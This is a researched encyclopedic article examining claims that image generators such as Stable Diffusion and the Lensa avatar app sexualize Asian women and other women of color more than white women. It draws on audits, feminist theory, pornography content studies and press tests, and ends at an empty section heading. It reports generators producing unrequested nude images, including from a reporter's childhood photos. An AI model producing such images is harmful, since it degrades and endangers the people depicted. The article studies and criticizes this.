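# Sexualized depiction of Asian women and other women of color by AI image generators

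## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

An image generator is a computer model that produces a picture from a written description (a prompt), a photograph, or both. Several became widely available in 2022, including Stable Diffusion, from the startup Stability AI. Users, reporters and researchers soon began to complain that these systems sexualize women, and do so more to Asian women and other women of color than to white women. ("Women of color" is an American term for women not regarded as white, including Asian women.) The complaint is mostly about ordinary requests. For example, a woman uploads selfies to an avatar app such as Lensa and some of the portraits show her undressed, or a researcher asks for a plain photo of a woman from Colombia and gets an image that emphasizes her breasts and hips.

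The testable claim is that, when prompts or photos are alike except for the person's race, generators return sexualized pictures of Asian women and other women of color more often than of white women. This raises three questions that people tend to treat as one: whether there is a gap, which groups and models it appears in, and what causes it. Answering one doesn't answer the others. A gap for Indian women in one release of Stable Diffusion would be weak evidence of a gap for Japanese women in the next release, and neither result would show whether the cause was the training pictures or something added afterwards.

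Prompts that are alike except for race are easy to write. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, used the phrase "a front-facing photo of a woman from" followed by one of 27 countries, and generated 50 pictures for each. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses a similar template for full-body photos, with six race labels, two genders and ten everyday contexts, such as eating an orange or standing on a skateboard. Photographs are much harder to match. Two women's selfies differ in age, clothes, pose and lighting as well as race, so complaints from app users are good evidence that sexualization happens but a poor basis for estimating the size of any racial gap.

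### How a generator makes a picture

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models, which are trained on captioned images. For the early Stable Diffusion models, these came from LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion captioned web images. During training, developers add random noise to an image and adjust the model until it can predict that noise using the caption. If a phrase regularly accompanies a certain kind of picture on the web, the model will tend to produce that kind of picture when given the phrase.

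A text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers. Stable Diffusion's encoder is a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The generator then starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by those numbers, and a decoder converts the result into pixels. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture every time. An audit (a systematic test over a fixed set of prompts) therefore needs many pictures per prompt, and a single shocking screenshot is almost no evidence of how often such pictures appear.

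Many products run finished pictures through a safety filter that blanks any it classes as sexual. Ghosh and Caliskan set out to study which faces Stable Diffusion version 2.1 produces for the word "person", and looked into sexualization only after black squares kept turning up among the pictures of women. For Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, the filter blanked 17 of 150 pictures. Those were presumably the most sexual ones, so any sexualization score computed from the remaining pictures is too low, especially for the groups whose pictures are blanked most often.

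Avatar apps add a stage of training. The user uploads perhaps ten or twenty selfies, and the app briefly trains an image generator on them so that a made-up word stands for that person. (Google researchers published a well-known method for this, DreamBooth, in 2022.) The app then inserts the word into prompts written by its developers, such as one for a portrait as an astronaut or a fantasy warrior. The extra training teaches the model a woman's face, but doesn't remove what the model already associated with women who look like her.

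### Requested and unrequested

The claim is mainly about unrequested sexualization, which happens when a generator produces a sexualized picture from a prompt that didn't ask for one, such as "a front-facing photo of a woman from Peru." Generators might also treat groups differently when users do ask for sexualized pictures, for example by typing "lingerie model," but that would be a separate finding, and the two counts should not be added together.

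Apps somewhat blur the line between requested and unrequested sexual images. A user who uploads headshots hasn't asked for anything sexual, but the app's developers may have done so in hidden prompts. The user still didn't request the result, but the prompts matter to anyone trying to find the cause, because the fault could lie in them and not in the model.

Words with no sexual meaning can also shift the result. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), a study of beauty standards in image models, found that negatively worded prompts produced images with higher ratings for sexual content, regardless of the gender of the person shown. An audit that compared "an ugly Asian woman" with "a white woman" therefore couldn't separate the effect of race from the effect of "ugly", so the prompts have to be identical except for the racial term.

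### Sexualization and the terms around it

Definitions of sexualization usually start from the American Psychological Association's *Report of the APA Task Force on the Sexualization of Girls* (2007). The task force held that a person is sexualized if any one of four conditions is met: the person's value comes only from sexual appeal or behavior, others hold the person to a standard that equates attractiveness with being sexy, others make the person into a thing for sexual use, or someone inappropriately imposes sexuality on the person. It stated that men and women can be sexualized as well as girls.

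This definition describes how people treat people, and it is awkward to apply to a single still picture. A generated woman has no life outside the picture, so it is unclear what it would mean for her value to come "only" from her sexual appeal. For pictures, a more practical definition of sexualization is depicting a person so that sexual appeal dominates, through nudity, clothing, pose or framing. The condition about imposed sexuality is still useful because it comes closest to what the app users object to.

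Objectification means treating or showing a person as a body or a thing for use. Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, listed seven ways of doing it:

- instrumentality: using the person as a tool
- denial of autonomy: treating the person as unable to decide for herself
- inertness: treating her as lacking agency
- fungibility: treating her as interchangeable with others
- violability: treating her as something it is permissible to break into
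- ownership: treating her as something to buy or sell
- denial of subjectivity: ignoring her experience and feelings

In Nussbaum's account, none of the seven features implies any other. She calls "objectification" "a relatively loose cluster-term" because people sometimes apply it when only one feature is present, though usually there are several. She also thinks that some forms are harmless, or even a good part of sexual life, where there is equality and consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification*, the philosopher Rae Langton later added reduction to body, reduction to appearance and silencing. The first two suit pictures better than most of Nussbaum's features do.

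Psychologists turned to the effects of objectification on women. Fredrickson and Roberts (1997), in *Objectification Theory*, proposed that girls and women in an objectifying culture learn to see their own bodies as an observer would, which leads to constant self-monitoring and more occasions for shame and anxiety. Calogero (2012), in *Objectification theory, self-objectification, and body image*, reviews the work that followed and classes sexual objectification as one type of sexualization. That seems right for sexual objectification, but Nussbaum notes that people use the word "objectification" mostly, not only, about sexual matters. Her own examples all involve sexual partners or would-be partners, but sex is more prominent in some than in others. In one, from a Henry James novel, a father and daughter look over their spouses as if they were priceless antiques.

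Nussbaum defines objectification as treating a human being as a thing, which is hard to apply to a picture made from a text prompt because the woman in it does not exist. *Representational and Attitudinal Sexual Objectification* (Rea, 2019) distinguishes objectification in representations from objectification in attitudes. A generator has no attitude toward anyone, so with text prompts the charge has to be about representation, meaning how the picture shows women of that group. An avatar is different because it shows a real woman.

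"Hypersexualization" has two meanings in the literature. The first is intense sexualization. Hatton and Trautner's *Equal Opportunity Objectification* (2011) scored more than 1,000 *Rolling Stone* covers on an 11-variable scale of sexualization and reported that women, but not men, were increasingly likely to be "hypersexualized" in this sense. In the argument over image generators, the word means sexualizing one group more than the prompt calls for and more than a comparison group. Both conditions matter. A model that undressed every woman equally would be a bad model, but it would not support a claim about race.

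Racial fetishization is sexual interest in people as members of a race, tied to stereotypes about that race. Nussbaum's concept of fungibility, treating people as interchangeable, is close to central to it, since any member of the group will do. Because fetishization concerns people's sexual interest, counting images cannot establish it. Ghosh and Caliskan conclude that Stable Diffusion perpetuates the Western fetishization of women of color, but they measured a difference in scores between prompts. Fetishization is their explanation for that difference, and it may well be right, but it needs separate evidence.

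### A swimsuit, a pose and a sari

Definitions like these can be hard to apply to actual pictures. An NSFW ("not safe for work") detector, a classifier that scores how sexual a picture is, may well give a high score to a picture of a woman in a swimsuit on a beach because it shows a lot of skin. But people wear swimsuits on beaches, so if the user asked for a beach, the swimsuit alone isn't sexualization. A low camera angle or an arched back might be. The useful test for the claim about race is to compare how women of different races are depicted in response to the same prompt. *Bias at the End of the Score* includes a suitable prompt, a person "next to a surfboard". If the Asian woman gets a string bikini and the white woman a wetsuit, there is a gap, even though both outfits suit the setting.

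A detector that looks for exposed skin will probably pass an image of a fully clothed woman kneeling with lowered eyes in front of the viewer. Yet denial of autonomy and inertness are both plausible readings of the image, and Calogero counts contorted or restrained postures among the standard marks of objectifying images. Whether the picture is also sexualized depends on what else is in it, because people also kneel to pray or to weed a garden. Nussbaum gives an example in which the objectification comes almost entirely from context. *Playboy* printed photographs of a clothed actress playing tennis, her skirt flying up, over the caption "Why We Love Tennis", which presented her as something to look at.

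In 2012, Caroline Heldman, a professor of politics, tried to make such judgments more consistent with a seven-question "Sex Object Test" on the sociology site The Society Pages. Its questions include whether the image shows only parts of a sexualized person's body, whether it shows the person as interchangeable, and whether it suggests that sexual availability is her defining characteristic. A "yes" to any question marks the image as objectifying. Readers objected that the question about using a body as a canvas would catch a woman proudly showing her own tattoos. Another reader raised the more serious problem that Heldman never defines "sexualized", a term most of the questions depend on. The test can therefore pick out objectifying pictures from among sexualized ones, but it can't settle whether the picture of the kneeling woman is sexualized.

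The sari is hard to judge for a different reason. Worn in the ordinary way, it often shows the midriff, which is unremarkable in much of South Asia. The sociologist Erin Hatton told PBS (2013) that what people consider acceptable to wear on the street differs from country to country. A detector doesn't account for this, so part of a high score for Indian women could come from ordinary dress. Ordinary dress probably doesn't explain all of Ghosh and Caliskan's result, because they also looked through the pictures themselves. They report that those of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Indian, Egyptian and Latin American women accentuated the breasts and hips. That framing is independent of the garment. A model could also produce a sari with a blouse far skimpier than anyone wears, and it would take someone who knows saris to notice.

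### Why race and gender have to be looked at together

The reason for examining race and sex together comes from employment law. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) discusses five Black women who sued General Motors over its seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a seniority-based layoff. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women, all of them white, for years before 1964. It then dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race discrimination suit against the company. They replied that this would defeat the purpose of their suit, since they were suing as Black women. The court refused to let them combine the two grounds into what it called a "super-remedy".

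So each test, applied separately, missed the harm. Crenshaw argues that under this reasoning, the law protected Black women only as far as their experience matched that of white women or of Black men. She notes that some other courts did recognize such claims. The core idea of what people now call intersectionality is that figures for race or gender alone may not show how a group defined by both is treated.

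An audit of a generator can fail in the same way. If it only compares women with men, it will show that women are sexualized more, but it may miss differences among women. If it compares nationalities with the genders mixed, including men makes any difference look smaller. In Ghosh and Caliskan's tests, the prompts for men produced no sexual results for any country, so the gap they found between countries was entirely among women.

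In *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, the second case Crenshaw describes, a court would not let a Black woman represent all of the company's female employees. She then had to prove discrimination from figures on Black women alone, who were too few for a statistically significant result. Auditors face the same trade-off, since every extra division by race, gender or country leaves fewer pictures in each group, but they can generate more pictures.

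### "Asian", "from Japan" and "of color"

A test must also specify which women its results are about. "Asian" in a prompt is a racial or ethnic label, "from Japan" is a nationality, and "woman of color" is a grouping that researchers apply afterwards and that hardly anyone would type into a generator. Ghosh and Caliskan wrote "a person from Asia" rather than "an Asian person" to avoid confusing an ethnicity with a continent.

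Ghosh and Caliskan's pictures for Asia were more like their pictures for Japan than those for Bangladesh. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, they scored 0.70 to 0.79 against Japan and 0.42 to 0.49 against Bangladesh, so a test that uses "from Asia" is testing something closer to Japan. Studies also define the labels differently. Ghosh and Caliskan include India in Asia, while *Bias at the End of the Score* has separate categories for "Asian", "Indian" and "Middle Eastern", so its scores for "Asian" women leave out Indian women.

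Whether AI image generators sexualize Asian women more than white women can depend on which Asian country is compared. In Ghosh and Caliskan's audit, pictures of women from India scored well above those of women from the UK for sexualization, while pictures of women from Japan scored slightly below. Pooling everyone as "women of color" would hide this difference, because the very high scores for Latin American women would raise an average that also includes groups with no gap.

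Nationality is not the same as race. Many British women are Asian and many Argentine women are white, regardless of what a generator draws for those countries. Ghosh and Caliskan chose not to sort the generated faces by race and described them only as lighter- or darker-skinned. Their audit has no score for "white women", so readers can only approximate one from the prompts for countries like the UK and Australia.

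## Racial fetishization in pictures made by people

Image generators learn from pictures and captions that people made, so a racial pattern in those pictures could explain a racial pattern in the output. Scholars had written about sexualized images of women of color for decades before 2022. Their work yields fairly specific predictions about which women a model would sexualize and how, but some of these predictions conflict.

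### Colonies, immigration law and wars

In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, photographers in European colonies sold pictures of local women, many of them partly undressed, as postcards or as records of ethnic "types". The Algerian writer Malek Alloula collected postcards from French Algeria in *The Colonial Harem* (1981). He argued that the photographers couldn't get into Algerian women's homes, so they hired models and posed them to match what French buyers imagined. Captions gave the model's supposed type, such as "Moorish woman", so buyers saw an ethnic label paired with a sexual pose. Image generators are trained on similar pairings.

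The Page Act of 1875 banned bringing women from China, Japan and other Asian countries into the United States for prostitution. Officials enforcing it treated Chinese women in general as likely prostitutes and kept most of them out, including wives. Sexual stereotypes were only part of the motive, because some of the law's supporters also wanted to stop Chinese workers from settling and having families.

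American troops occupied Japan after 1945 and later fought in Korea and Vietnam. Prostitution grew up around their bases and in places where they took leave, such as Thailand. Many soldiers married Japanese women, but many others met Asian women mainly as bar workers or prostitutes. Zheng (2016), in *Why Yellow Fever Isn't Flattering*, cites a large body of research in which such practices, along with sex tourism and the mail-order bride trade, both reinforced and were reinforced by portrayals of Asian women in American films and pornography.

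### The stereotypes differ by group

In a 1989 essay, the filmmaker and critic Renee Tajima divided American screen images of Asian women into two types. As *Gender, Race, and Aggression in Mainstream Pornography* (Shor and Golriz, 2018) summarizes them, the "lotus blossom" is innocent, childlike, passive and eager to please her man, while the "dragon lady" is seductive, cunning and deceitful. Characters of both types are often prostitutes or concubines. The main difference is whether the woman's sexuality serves white men or threatens them.

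Zheng describes a later type, the "sexual model minority", which adds a work ethic and family values to sex appeal. Zheng also cites research on the "gendering" of races, in which people stereotype Asians as feminine and Black people as masculine. These racial stereotypes reinforce the stereotype of women as feminine for Asian women and conflict with it for Black women.

The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins uses the term "controlling images" for stereotypes that make a group's low position look natural. Her examples for Black women include the mammy, the matriarch, the welfare mother and the Jezebel. The image of the Jezebel as lustful and promiscuous dates from slavery and served to excuse sexual assault. The mammy, a devoted household servant, is nearly asexual. American stereotypes of Black women are therefore not all sexual, but the one scholars mostly describe in pornography is the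 Jezebel.

Latinas appear less often in this research. According to the studies Shor and Golriz review, the few films and music videos that give Latinas a substantial part tend to portray them as exotic seductresses or hot-tempered "spitfires", with the camera focused on their breasts, hips and buttocks.

In *The Hypersexuality of Race* (2007), the film scholar Celine Parreñas Shimizu writes that American film and pornography define Asian women by an excess of sexuality. But she argues that performers and viewers can also find pleasure and self-expression in these roles, and that insisting on respectable images would deny Asian women a sexuality of their own. This is a reasonable defense of performers who take such roles, but it has little bearing on a woman who uploads headshots to an app and gets back a nude she didn't request.

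### Is a racial preference only a taste?

"Yellow fever" is slang for a preference for Asian women or, less often, Asian men. People who have the preference often say it is no different from liking blondes. Zheng, a philosopher, calls this the Mere Preferences Argument and sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. It isn't wrong to have a sexual preference for a hair color, an eye color or some other physical trait that has nothing to do with race.
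2. A preference for physical traits associated with a race is no different.
3. Therefore, a "mere" preference for such traits isn't wrong either.

Critics could reject the first premise, because ordinary beauty standards already disadvantage people who don't meet them. Zheng thinks this reply has considerable merit but sets it aside. Critics more often reject the second premise and say that the man is really attracted to a stereotype. Zheng is sympathetic to this reply too. In an interview study by Bitna Kim, nearly all the men began by denying that Asian women are submissive, then described them as submissive in one way or another. But nobody can be sure of another person's motives. The philosopher Raja Halwani argues that some racial preferences may involve no stereotype, and Zheng grants that one could come from something as accidental as a first girlfriend.

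Zheng therefore rejects the second premise because of the preferences' effects, whatever their origin. The preferences burden Asian women, who have to wonder whether a man is interested in them or in their race. Women in the interviews and articles Zheng cites describe feeling replaceable and being seen as "sexy" only in a separate Asian category. Blondes may have similar doubts, but they have no comparable history of exclusion and colonization, and hair color doesn't affect a person's chances in housing, health and work the way race does.

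The second effect concerns what the preference means in public. Zheng points out that white people mostly date other white people, yet there is no term "white fever". A preference for Asian women seems to need explaining, and people explain it with the familiar stereotypes, whatever the man who has it thinks. Zheng compares this to a word that can offend even when the speaker doesn't mean it to.

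Zheng considers three objections:

- **The argument proves too much.** It might also condemn preferring one gender. Zheng is willing to consider accepting that result, but also notes that people don't usually feel depersonalized because a partner is attracted to their gender.
- **Some fetishes might help groups that others find unattractive.** Zheng replies that people in those groups report the same discomfort, although some may think it a price worth paying.
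- **Nobody chooses their desires.** Zheng answers that people can still examine them, and that the main target should be the social pattern and not the individual.

There is better evidence that racial fetishization burdens some women than that racial preferences inevitably reinforce stereotypes. First-person accounts establish the burden, though not how many women carry it. The main experimental support for the second claim is a 2013 study by Kay and colleagues, in which exposure to positive stereotypes made people more ready to apply negative ones. That support is indirect, because hearing a stereotype isn't the same as knowing whom other people like to date.

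Still, an argument from effects suits image generators better than an argument from motives, because a model has no desires to examine and its developers may never have thought about race. If an app gives an Asian woman nude pictures and gives her white friend pictures of astronauts, she has the same reason to wonder whether it was because of her race. The argument also doesn't require white men in general to prefer Asian women, and Zheng describes the evidence for such a preference from dating behavior as mixed.

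### Counts of aggression in pornography

Studies of pornographic videos show how women in each racial group are sexualized, and most of them measure aggression. They can't show which group is sexualized most, because every woman in these videos is sexualized.

Yanyan Zhou and Bryant Paul (2016), in *Lotus Blossom or Dragon Lady*, drew a random sample of 170 videos from the "Asian Women" category of XVideos, a free pornography site. Compared with videos in other categories, such as "blonde" and "teen", these contained fewer aggressive acts toward women and less objectification, but the women also had less agency. Fight the New Drug, an anti-pornography group, reprinted excerpts from the study in *Porn Perpetuates Racist Stereotypes of Asian Women, Study Finds* (2022), in which Zhou and Paul describe women who wait for men to start sex. They concluded that the women were much closer to the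 lotus blossom stereotype than to the dragon lady stereotype.

Shor and Golriz expected a similar result. They predicted that Black women would face the most aggression, followed by Latinas, white women and Asian women. They tested this on 172 of the most-watched videos on Pornhub, each with at least two million views. Two coders looked for twelve kinds of visible aggression, including hair pulling, spanking and choking. They also recorded nonconsensual aggression, meaning that the man ignored signs that the woman was unwilling. For the four largest groups of women, the share of videos with each feature was:

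| Women | Videos | Visible aggression | Nonconsensual aggression | Aggressive title | Affection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White American | 63 | 30.2% | 14.3% | 23.8% | 11.1% |
| Black | 42 | 33.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Latina | 27 | 51.9% | 7.4% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| East Asian | 28 | 75.0% | 35.7% | 14.3% | 3.6% |

The prediction failed for Black women. It also failed for Asian women, who faced the most aggression and received the least affection. The groups are small, but the difference between Asian women (21 of 28 videos) and white women (19 of 63) is large. Selection probably explains part of it. Most of the white women's videos came from Pornhub's overall most-watched list, while all of the Asian women's came from lists for particular categories, whose videos had fewer views. In this sample, videos with more views were less aggressive. After adjusting for views, length, the man's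 race and other factors, Shor and Golriz still found that the odds of visible aggression were about five times as high for Asian women and for Latinas as for white women.

Shor and Golriz report slightly more aggression toward Asian women in Western productions than in Japanese ones, which included all the videos with Asian men. This suggests that Japanese pornography may not explain the aggression, even though it has popular genres built around force. But the comparison is weak, because only about 13 videos paired a white man with an Asian woman.

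The two studies disagree about aggression, perhaps because one sampled videos at random and the other chose popular ones. They also used different sites and measures. Both found that the women were mostly passive and submissive. Shor and Golriz had wondered whether the aggression meant that Asian women were being cast as dragon ladies who needed taming, but they didn't get that impression from watching the videos. They suggest that the men in them treat a lack of resistance as encouragement.

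The evidence on Black women conflicts as well. *Racism and sexism in interracial pornography* (Cowan and Campbell, 1994) coded 119 white and 133 Black women in 54 videocassettes. White men were more aggressive toward Black women than toward white women, while Black men were more aggressive toward white women. *Worse Than Objects* (Fritz, Paul and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,741 scenes from Pornhub and XVideos, 118 of them with Black women. It found that Black women were more often the targets of aggression than white women, and that scenes with Black couples had the most aggression. The sexual acts didn't vary significantly by race.

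Again, the sampling may explain the disagreement. Fritz and colleagues picked videos at random from the largest categories, without regard to popularity, according to Fight the New Drug's *Study Shows Porn Uses Racist Stereotypes to Portray Black Men and Women* (2022). Shor and Golriz themselves suggest that Black women may fare worse in less popular videos. Random samples are probably better for predicting what a model learns, because a program that collects images from the web doesn't weight them by views, although popular images do get copied more. This favors the finding of more aggression toward Black women and Zhou and Paul's finding of less aggression toward Asian women.

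There is little research on other groups. *Hijab Pornography* examined 50 videos of women in hijab and found aggression toward women in every one, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the hijab had to do with the aggression. Viewers interviewed for Shor and Seida's book *Aggression in Pornography* (2021) disagreed about which race of performer was most likely to face aggression.

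### Titles, tags and search results

The words that people attach to sexual pictures also affect what a generator learns. In *Flattening Fantasies*, Chandio, Khalid and colleagues (2026) analyzed the titles of 5.4 million videos on the pornography site xHamster. Uploaders had tagged about a third of the videos with a nationality. For each nationality, the researchers looked for words common in the titles of its videos but rare in those of other nationalities.

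Many of these words fit old stereotypes. "Hijab" and "muslim" were among the 20 most characteristic words for videos tagged Saudi. French and Saudi titles shared "beurette", French slang for women of North African origin, which Chandio and colleagues connect to French colonial rule. Words for women in Japanese titles included "nurse" and "saleswoman", and Indian titles often mentioned sisters-in-law and maids. But American titles also invoked a family taboo, with "mom", so not every word distinctive of a nationality's titles is a racial stereotype.

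Chandio and colleagues also compared each nationality's video titles with a random mix of titles from the whole site, on a scale where 1 means identical wording. Videos without a nationality tag scored 0.98 and American ones 0.93, which suggests that American is close to the default. The scores for other countries don't reliably measure exoticism. German videos scored 0.53, below Colombian (0.72) and Nigerian (0.71) ones, probably because many of their titles are in German.

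Tags can also link race to aggression. *Algorithms of arousal* (Toth-Rohonyi, 2025), a Harvard bachelor's thesis, used automated browsers with no viewing history to collect Pornhub's recommendations. Videos with women of color had aggressive tags or categories more often, especially in search results. But in Shor and Golriz's smaller sample, aggressive titles were most common for videos with white women. Videos pairing a Black man with a white woman were especially likely to have aggressive titles, so a title can carry a racial stereotype that isn't about the woman.

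Ordinary web searches for women and girls of color have also returned pornography. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), the information scholar Safiya Umoja Noble describes searching Google for "black girls" in 2011 and getting a pornographic site as the top result. Searches for Asian and Latina girls also returned sexualized results. By August 2012, pornography no longer led the results for "black girls", but Noble reports that it was still prominent for Latinas and Asians. In 2022, Google told Reuters that it had cut explicit results by 30% over the past year for searches such as "Latina teenager".

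Noble's searches are the closest precedent for unrequested sexualization by an image generator, since the phrase "black girls" isn't sexual. But they don't measure how often the phrase appears with pornography, because search rankings also depend on links and on how hard sites compete for a phrase. The results were also repaired unevenly, improving for one group while those for others lagged behind.

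### What a model trained on these pictures should do

The amount of pornography showing each racial group does not explain why image generators sexualize women of color more than white women. White women made up about 82% of the women in the videos that Shor and Golriz took from Pornhub's overall most-watched list, and Toth-Rohonyi found mainly white women in the site's advertisements. If generators reproduced the most common kind of sexual picture, they would sexualize white women most.

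A word's effect on how sexual the generated pictures are should depend on what share of the training material associated with it is sexual. In an invented example, a training set has a million pictures captioned "woman", 50,000 of them pornographic, and 20,000 captioned "Asian woman", 8,000 of them pornographic. Most of the pornography is under "woman", but the share is 5% there and 40% under "Asian woman", so adding "Asian" to a prompt makes a sexual picture much more likely. Searches of the training data could show whether real captions follow this pattern. If they do, racial labels that pornography sites use as categories, such as "Asian" and "Latina", should have a stronger effect than phrases like "a woman from Japan". The effect should probably be weaker still for uploaded selfies, where the model has only the woman's appearance as input.

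Sexualized depictions are likely to differ by group. Research on East Asian women suggests they will be shown as youthful, passive and eager to please, and less often as the dragon lady. For Middle Eastern and North African women, it suggests exotic costume, especially veils. Depictions of South Asian women are harder to predict because the most distinctive words in Indian titles are about family and household roles, and many are in Indian languages that an English prompt wouldn't match.

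For Black women, the Jezebel stereotype predicts strong sexualization and the masculine stereotype predicts less, so either result could be explained afterwards. The findings on aggression don't help much for any group, because an ordinary portrait prompt produces a picture of only one person. They are more relevant to sexual scenes that users request.

Image generators are likely to emphasize the body in pictures of Latinas, especially the breasts and hips. Ghosh and Caliskan saw this in their audit's pictures of Latin American women, and the stereotype was in the literature long before then. An NSFW detector that looks for bare skin would probably score these pictures higher than pictures of passive, clothed East Asian women, even if the model stereotypes both groups equally.

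## Avatar apps and other products: what users and reporters saw

The best-known complaints concern Lensa, a photo-editing app that Prisma Labs launched in 2018. It became popular in late November 2022, when Prisma Labs added "Magic Avatars", a feature that turns selfies into portraits with labels such as "fairy princess" and "astronaut". More than 17 million people downloaded the app between the feature's release and December 11, according to company figures in O'Brien's (2022) Wall Street Journal article, *‘Magic’ AI Avatars Are Already Losing Their Charm*.

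Lensa users stated a gender, uploaded 10 to 20 photos and paid $5.99 for 100 avatars. According to Prisma Labs' *Lensa's Magic Avatars Explained*, the company gave a separate copy of Stable Diffusion about ten minutes of extra training on each customer's photos, and afterwards deleted both the copy and the photos.

### Heikkilä and two colleagues

Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, tried the avatar app Lensa after it portrayed some of her colleagues as astronauts and warriors. Of her 100 avatars, 16 were topless, and another 14 put her in skimpy clothes and sexualized poses. Heikkilä has Asian heritage, and she wrote that this seemed to be the only thing the model had picked up from her selfies. She got images of generic Asian women who looked like anime or video game characters. A couple of the avatars appeared to be crying.

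A colleague of Chinese heritage got similar results. A white colleague got far fewer sexualized pictures, "with only a couple of nudes and hints of cleavage". Heikkilä gave no exact count for either colleague.

In a newsletter for MIT Technology Review, Heikkilä called the experience "crushingly disappointing". She was used to being sexualized by men and mistaken for the other Asian person in the room, but hadn't expected it from an app. She also minded that her colleagues were recognizable in their avatars and she wasn't. Similarly, the women in Zheng's sources say racial fetishization makes them feel replaceable.

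### Other users' results

Mia Mercado, who is half white and half Filipina, described a milder experience in The Cut's *Why Do All My AI Avatars Have Huge Boobs?* and reported no nudes. She uploaded 13 photos of her face, two of which showed a hint of cleavage. Most of the 100 avatars showed an "ambiguously Asian woman" who could have been a distant relative, and about a quarter had a very large chest.

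Mercado also bought 100 avatars of her husband, who is white. None seemed oversexualized to her, and most looked a lot like him. But he differs from her in both race and gender, so the comparison can't separate the effect of race from that of gender.

For *A.I. is holding a mirror to our society* (2024), Kate Miltner of the University of Sheffield collected 135 English-language articles about Lensa from November 2022 to July 2023. The study includes several more accounts. Nicole Clark of Polygon, who is Taiwanese and white, got some "random cleavage" in one image but no nudes. Olivia Snow, a researcher writing in Wired, reported that many users, mainly women, had received nudes after uploading only headshots. A woman of Asian descent told Snow that in the pictures where she didn't look white, the app gave her a facial expression taken from erotic manga.

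Snow tested Lensa's adults-only rule by uploading photos of herself as a child and an adolescent, and the app returned nude images. According to *Avatars Gone Wild*, a summary of the press tests, it also returned nudes when she uploaded pictures of herself at academic conferences. Her test is some of the strongest evidence that Lensa sexualized people without being asked to, but it wasn't designed to compare races.

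The Guardian ran photos of three famous women through Lensa. The app gave Shirley Chisholm, the first Black woman elected to the US Congress, a wasp waist. It turned the feminist writer Betty Friedan, who was white, into a full-chested young woman in a slip dress. The only nude in this small test was of the aviator Amelia Earhart, who was also white.

Black users mostly complained that Lensa made them look white, not that it sexualized them. Anna Horn, a PhD student in England, told O'Brien that many of her avatars looked like white women with full lips. Miltner quotes similar complaints from other Black women, and Mercado quotes the online creator Quen Blackwell, who said that the app had made her look like a slave. If Lensa drew a Black woman as white, any sexualization in that picture would be better evidence of how the model depicts white women than of how it depicts Black women.

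Latinas are nearly absent from these accounts, even though Latin American women had the highest scores in Ghosh and Caliskan's audit. The Latin American press did cover Lensa. Of the 135 articles in Miltner's study, 42 came from Mexico, but only eight of those 42 mentioned biased content. Many of the Mexican articles were about politicians and celebrities who had posted their avatars.

### The same woman under a different setting

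Heikkilä also told the app that she was male. She still got some female nudes and sexualized poses, but other avatars were clothed and in neutral poses. In several she wore a white coat, like a doctor or a chef. She found these pictures more realistic and guessed that the male setting used different prompts.

This is the closest thing to an experiment in the Lensa episode, because the woman stayed the same while the setting changed. The hidden prompts seem to have caused some of the sexualization, since the results improved, but not all of it, since some nudes remained.

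Those remaining nudes may have had little to do with race. A writer for The Riveter (2022) ran the same selfies through all three gender settings. Three of the ten "cyborg" portraits under "other" had prominent breasts, and so did the cyborgs under "male". But every "astronaut" and "sci-fi" portrait under "male" looked like Don Draper, the square-jawed lead of *Mad Men*. So in some styles, training on a woman's photos may be enough to produce a female body under the male setting.

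The styles differed by gender. Mercado and her husband each got ten, and only three were the same: Anime, Stylish and Cosmic. Hers also included Fairy Princess and Kawaii (Japanese for "cute"), while his included Astronaut, Superhero and Rock Star. A fairy princess is likely to be shown in less clothing than an astronaut, so the difference in styles explains some of the gender gap, regardless of what the model has learned about women.

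Style also affected how Asian a user looked. Clark appeared more East Asian in the Kawaii pictures and white in those labeled Light and Fantasy. This complicates any racial comparison, because if the anime styles tend to produce both Asian faces and revealing outfits, a user could reasonably conclude that one caused the other.

### Prisma Labs' reply

Prisma Labs told Heikkilä that "sporadic sexualization" happens to people of all genders, though in different ways. It said Stable Diffusion had learned from unfiltered web data and picked up "the existing biases of humankind". It also said neither Prisma Labs nor Stability AI could "consciously apply any representation biases". Guinness's *The good and the bad of Lensa’s AI portraits* quotes the company's FAQ, which gave much the same answer to a question about why female users tended to get an oversexualized look.

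The reply doesn't address the complaint about race, because Asian women could get more sexualized avatars than white women even if men got them too. The point about conscious bias is also irrelevant, since few critics thought anyone at the company meant to undress Asian women.

The web data probably explains a good deal of the sexualization. Heikkilä had reported in September 2022 that searching the training data for "Asian" returned almost only pornography. But Prisma Labs also chose the model, the styles and the prompts, and it apparently left off the safety filter that came with Stable Diffusion. Ryan Steed, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University who studied bias in image generators, told Heikkilä that somebody has to decide whether to take steps against such biases.

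A spokesperson also told O'Brien that results "highly depend on the quality of inputs". One customer, the technology executive Sarah White, had varied her photos to find out why she kept getting sexualized pictures. She bought three batches of avatars, 350 in all, using different photos each time, and for one batch she used only pictures of her face. She was fully clothed in every photo she uploaded, but some of the avatars were topless.

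TechCrunch uploaded 15 ordinary photos of an actor and got harmless avatars. It then added five pictures with the actor's face edited onto topless bodies, and 11 of the next 100 avatars were topless. Someone could therefore abuse the app deliberately by uploading edited photos, but that doesn't explain what happened to White or Heikkilä.

Prisma Labs said it was working on the problem and had adjusted how the model related certain words to images, but gave no details. It later removed the question about female users from its FAQ and added a statement that Lensa had introduced moderation of NSFW content. The December 2022 results therefore describe the app as it was then.

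Miltner mainly criticizes the press. She argues that most coverage repeated the company's claim that the app merely reflects society, and so made the harm look unavoidable. Only one article in her collection, an opinion piece by the artist Molly Crabapple, called for deleting the training data and withdrawing the models. Her criticism seems fair for much of the coverage, but less so for Heikkilä's article, which featured Steed's objection prominently.

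### How much the Lensa accounts can establish

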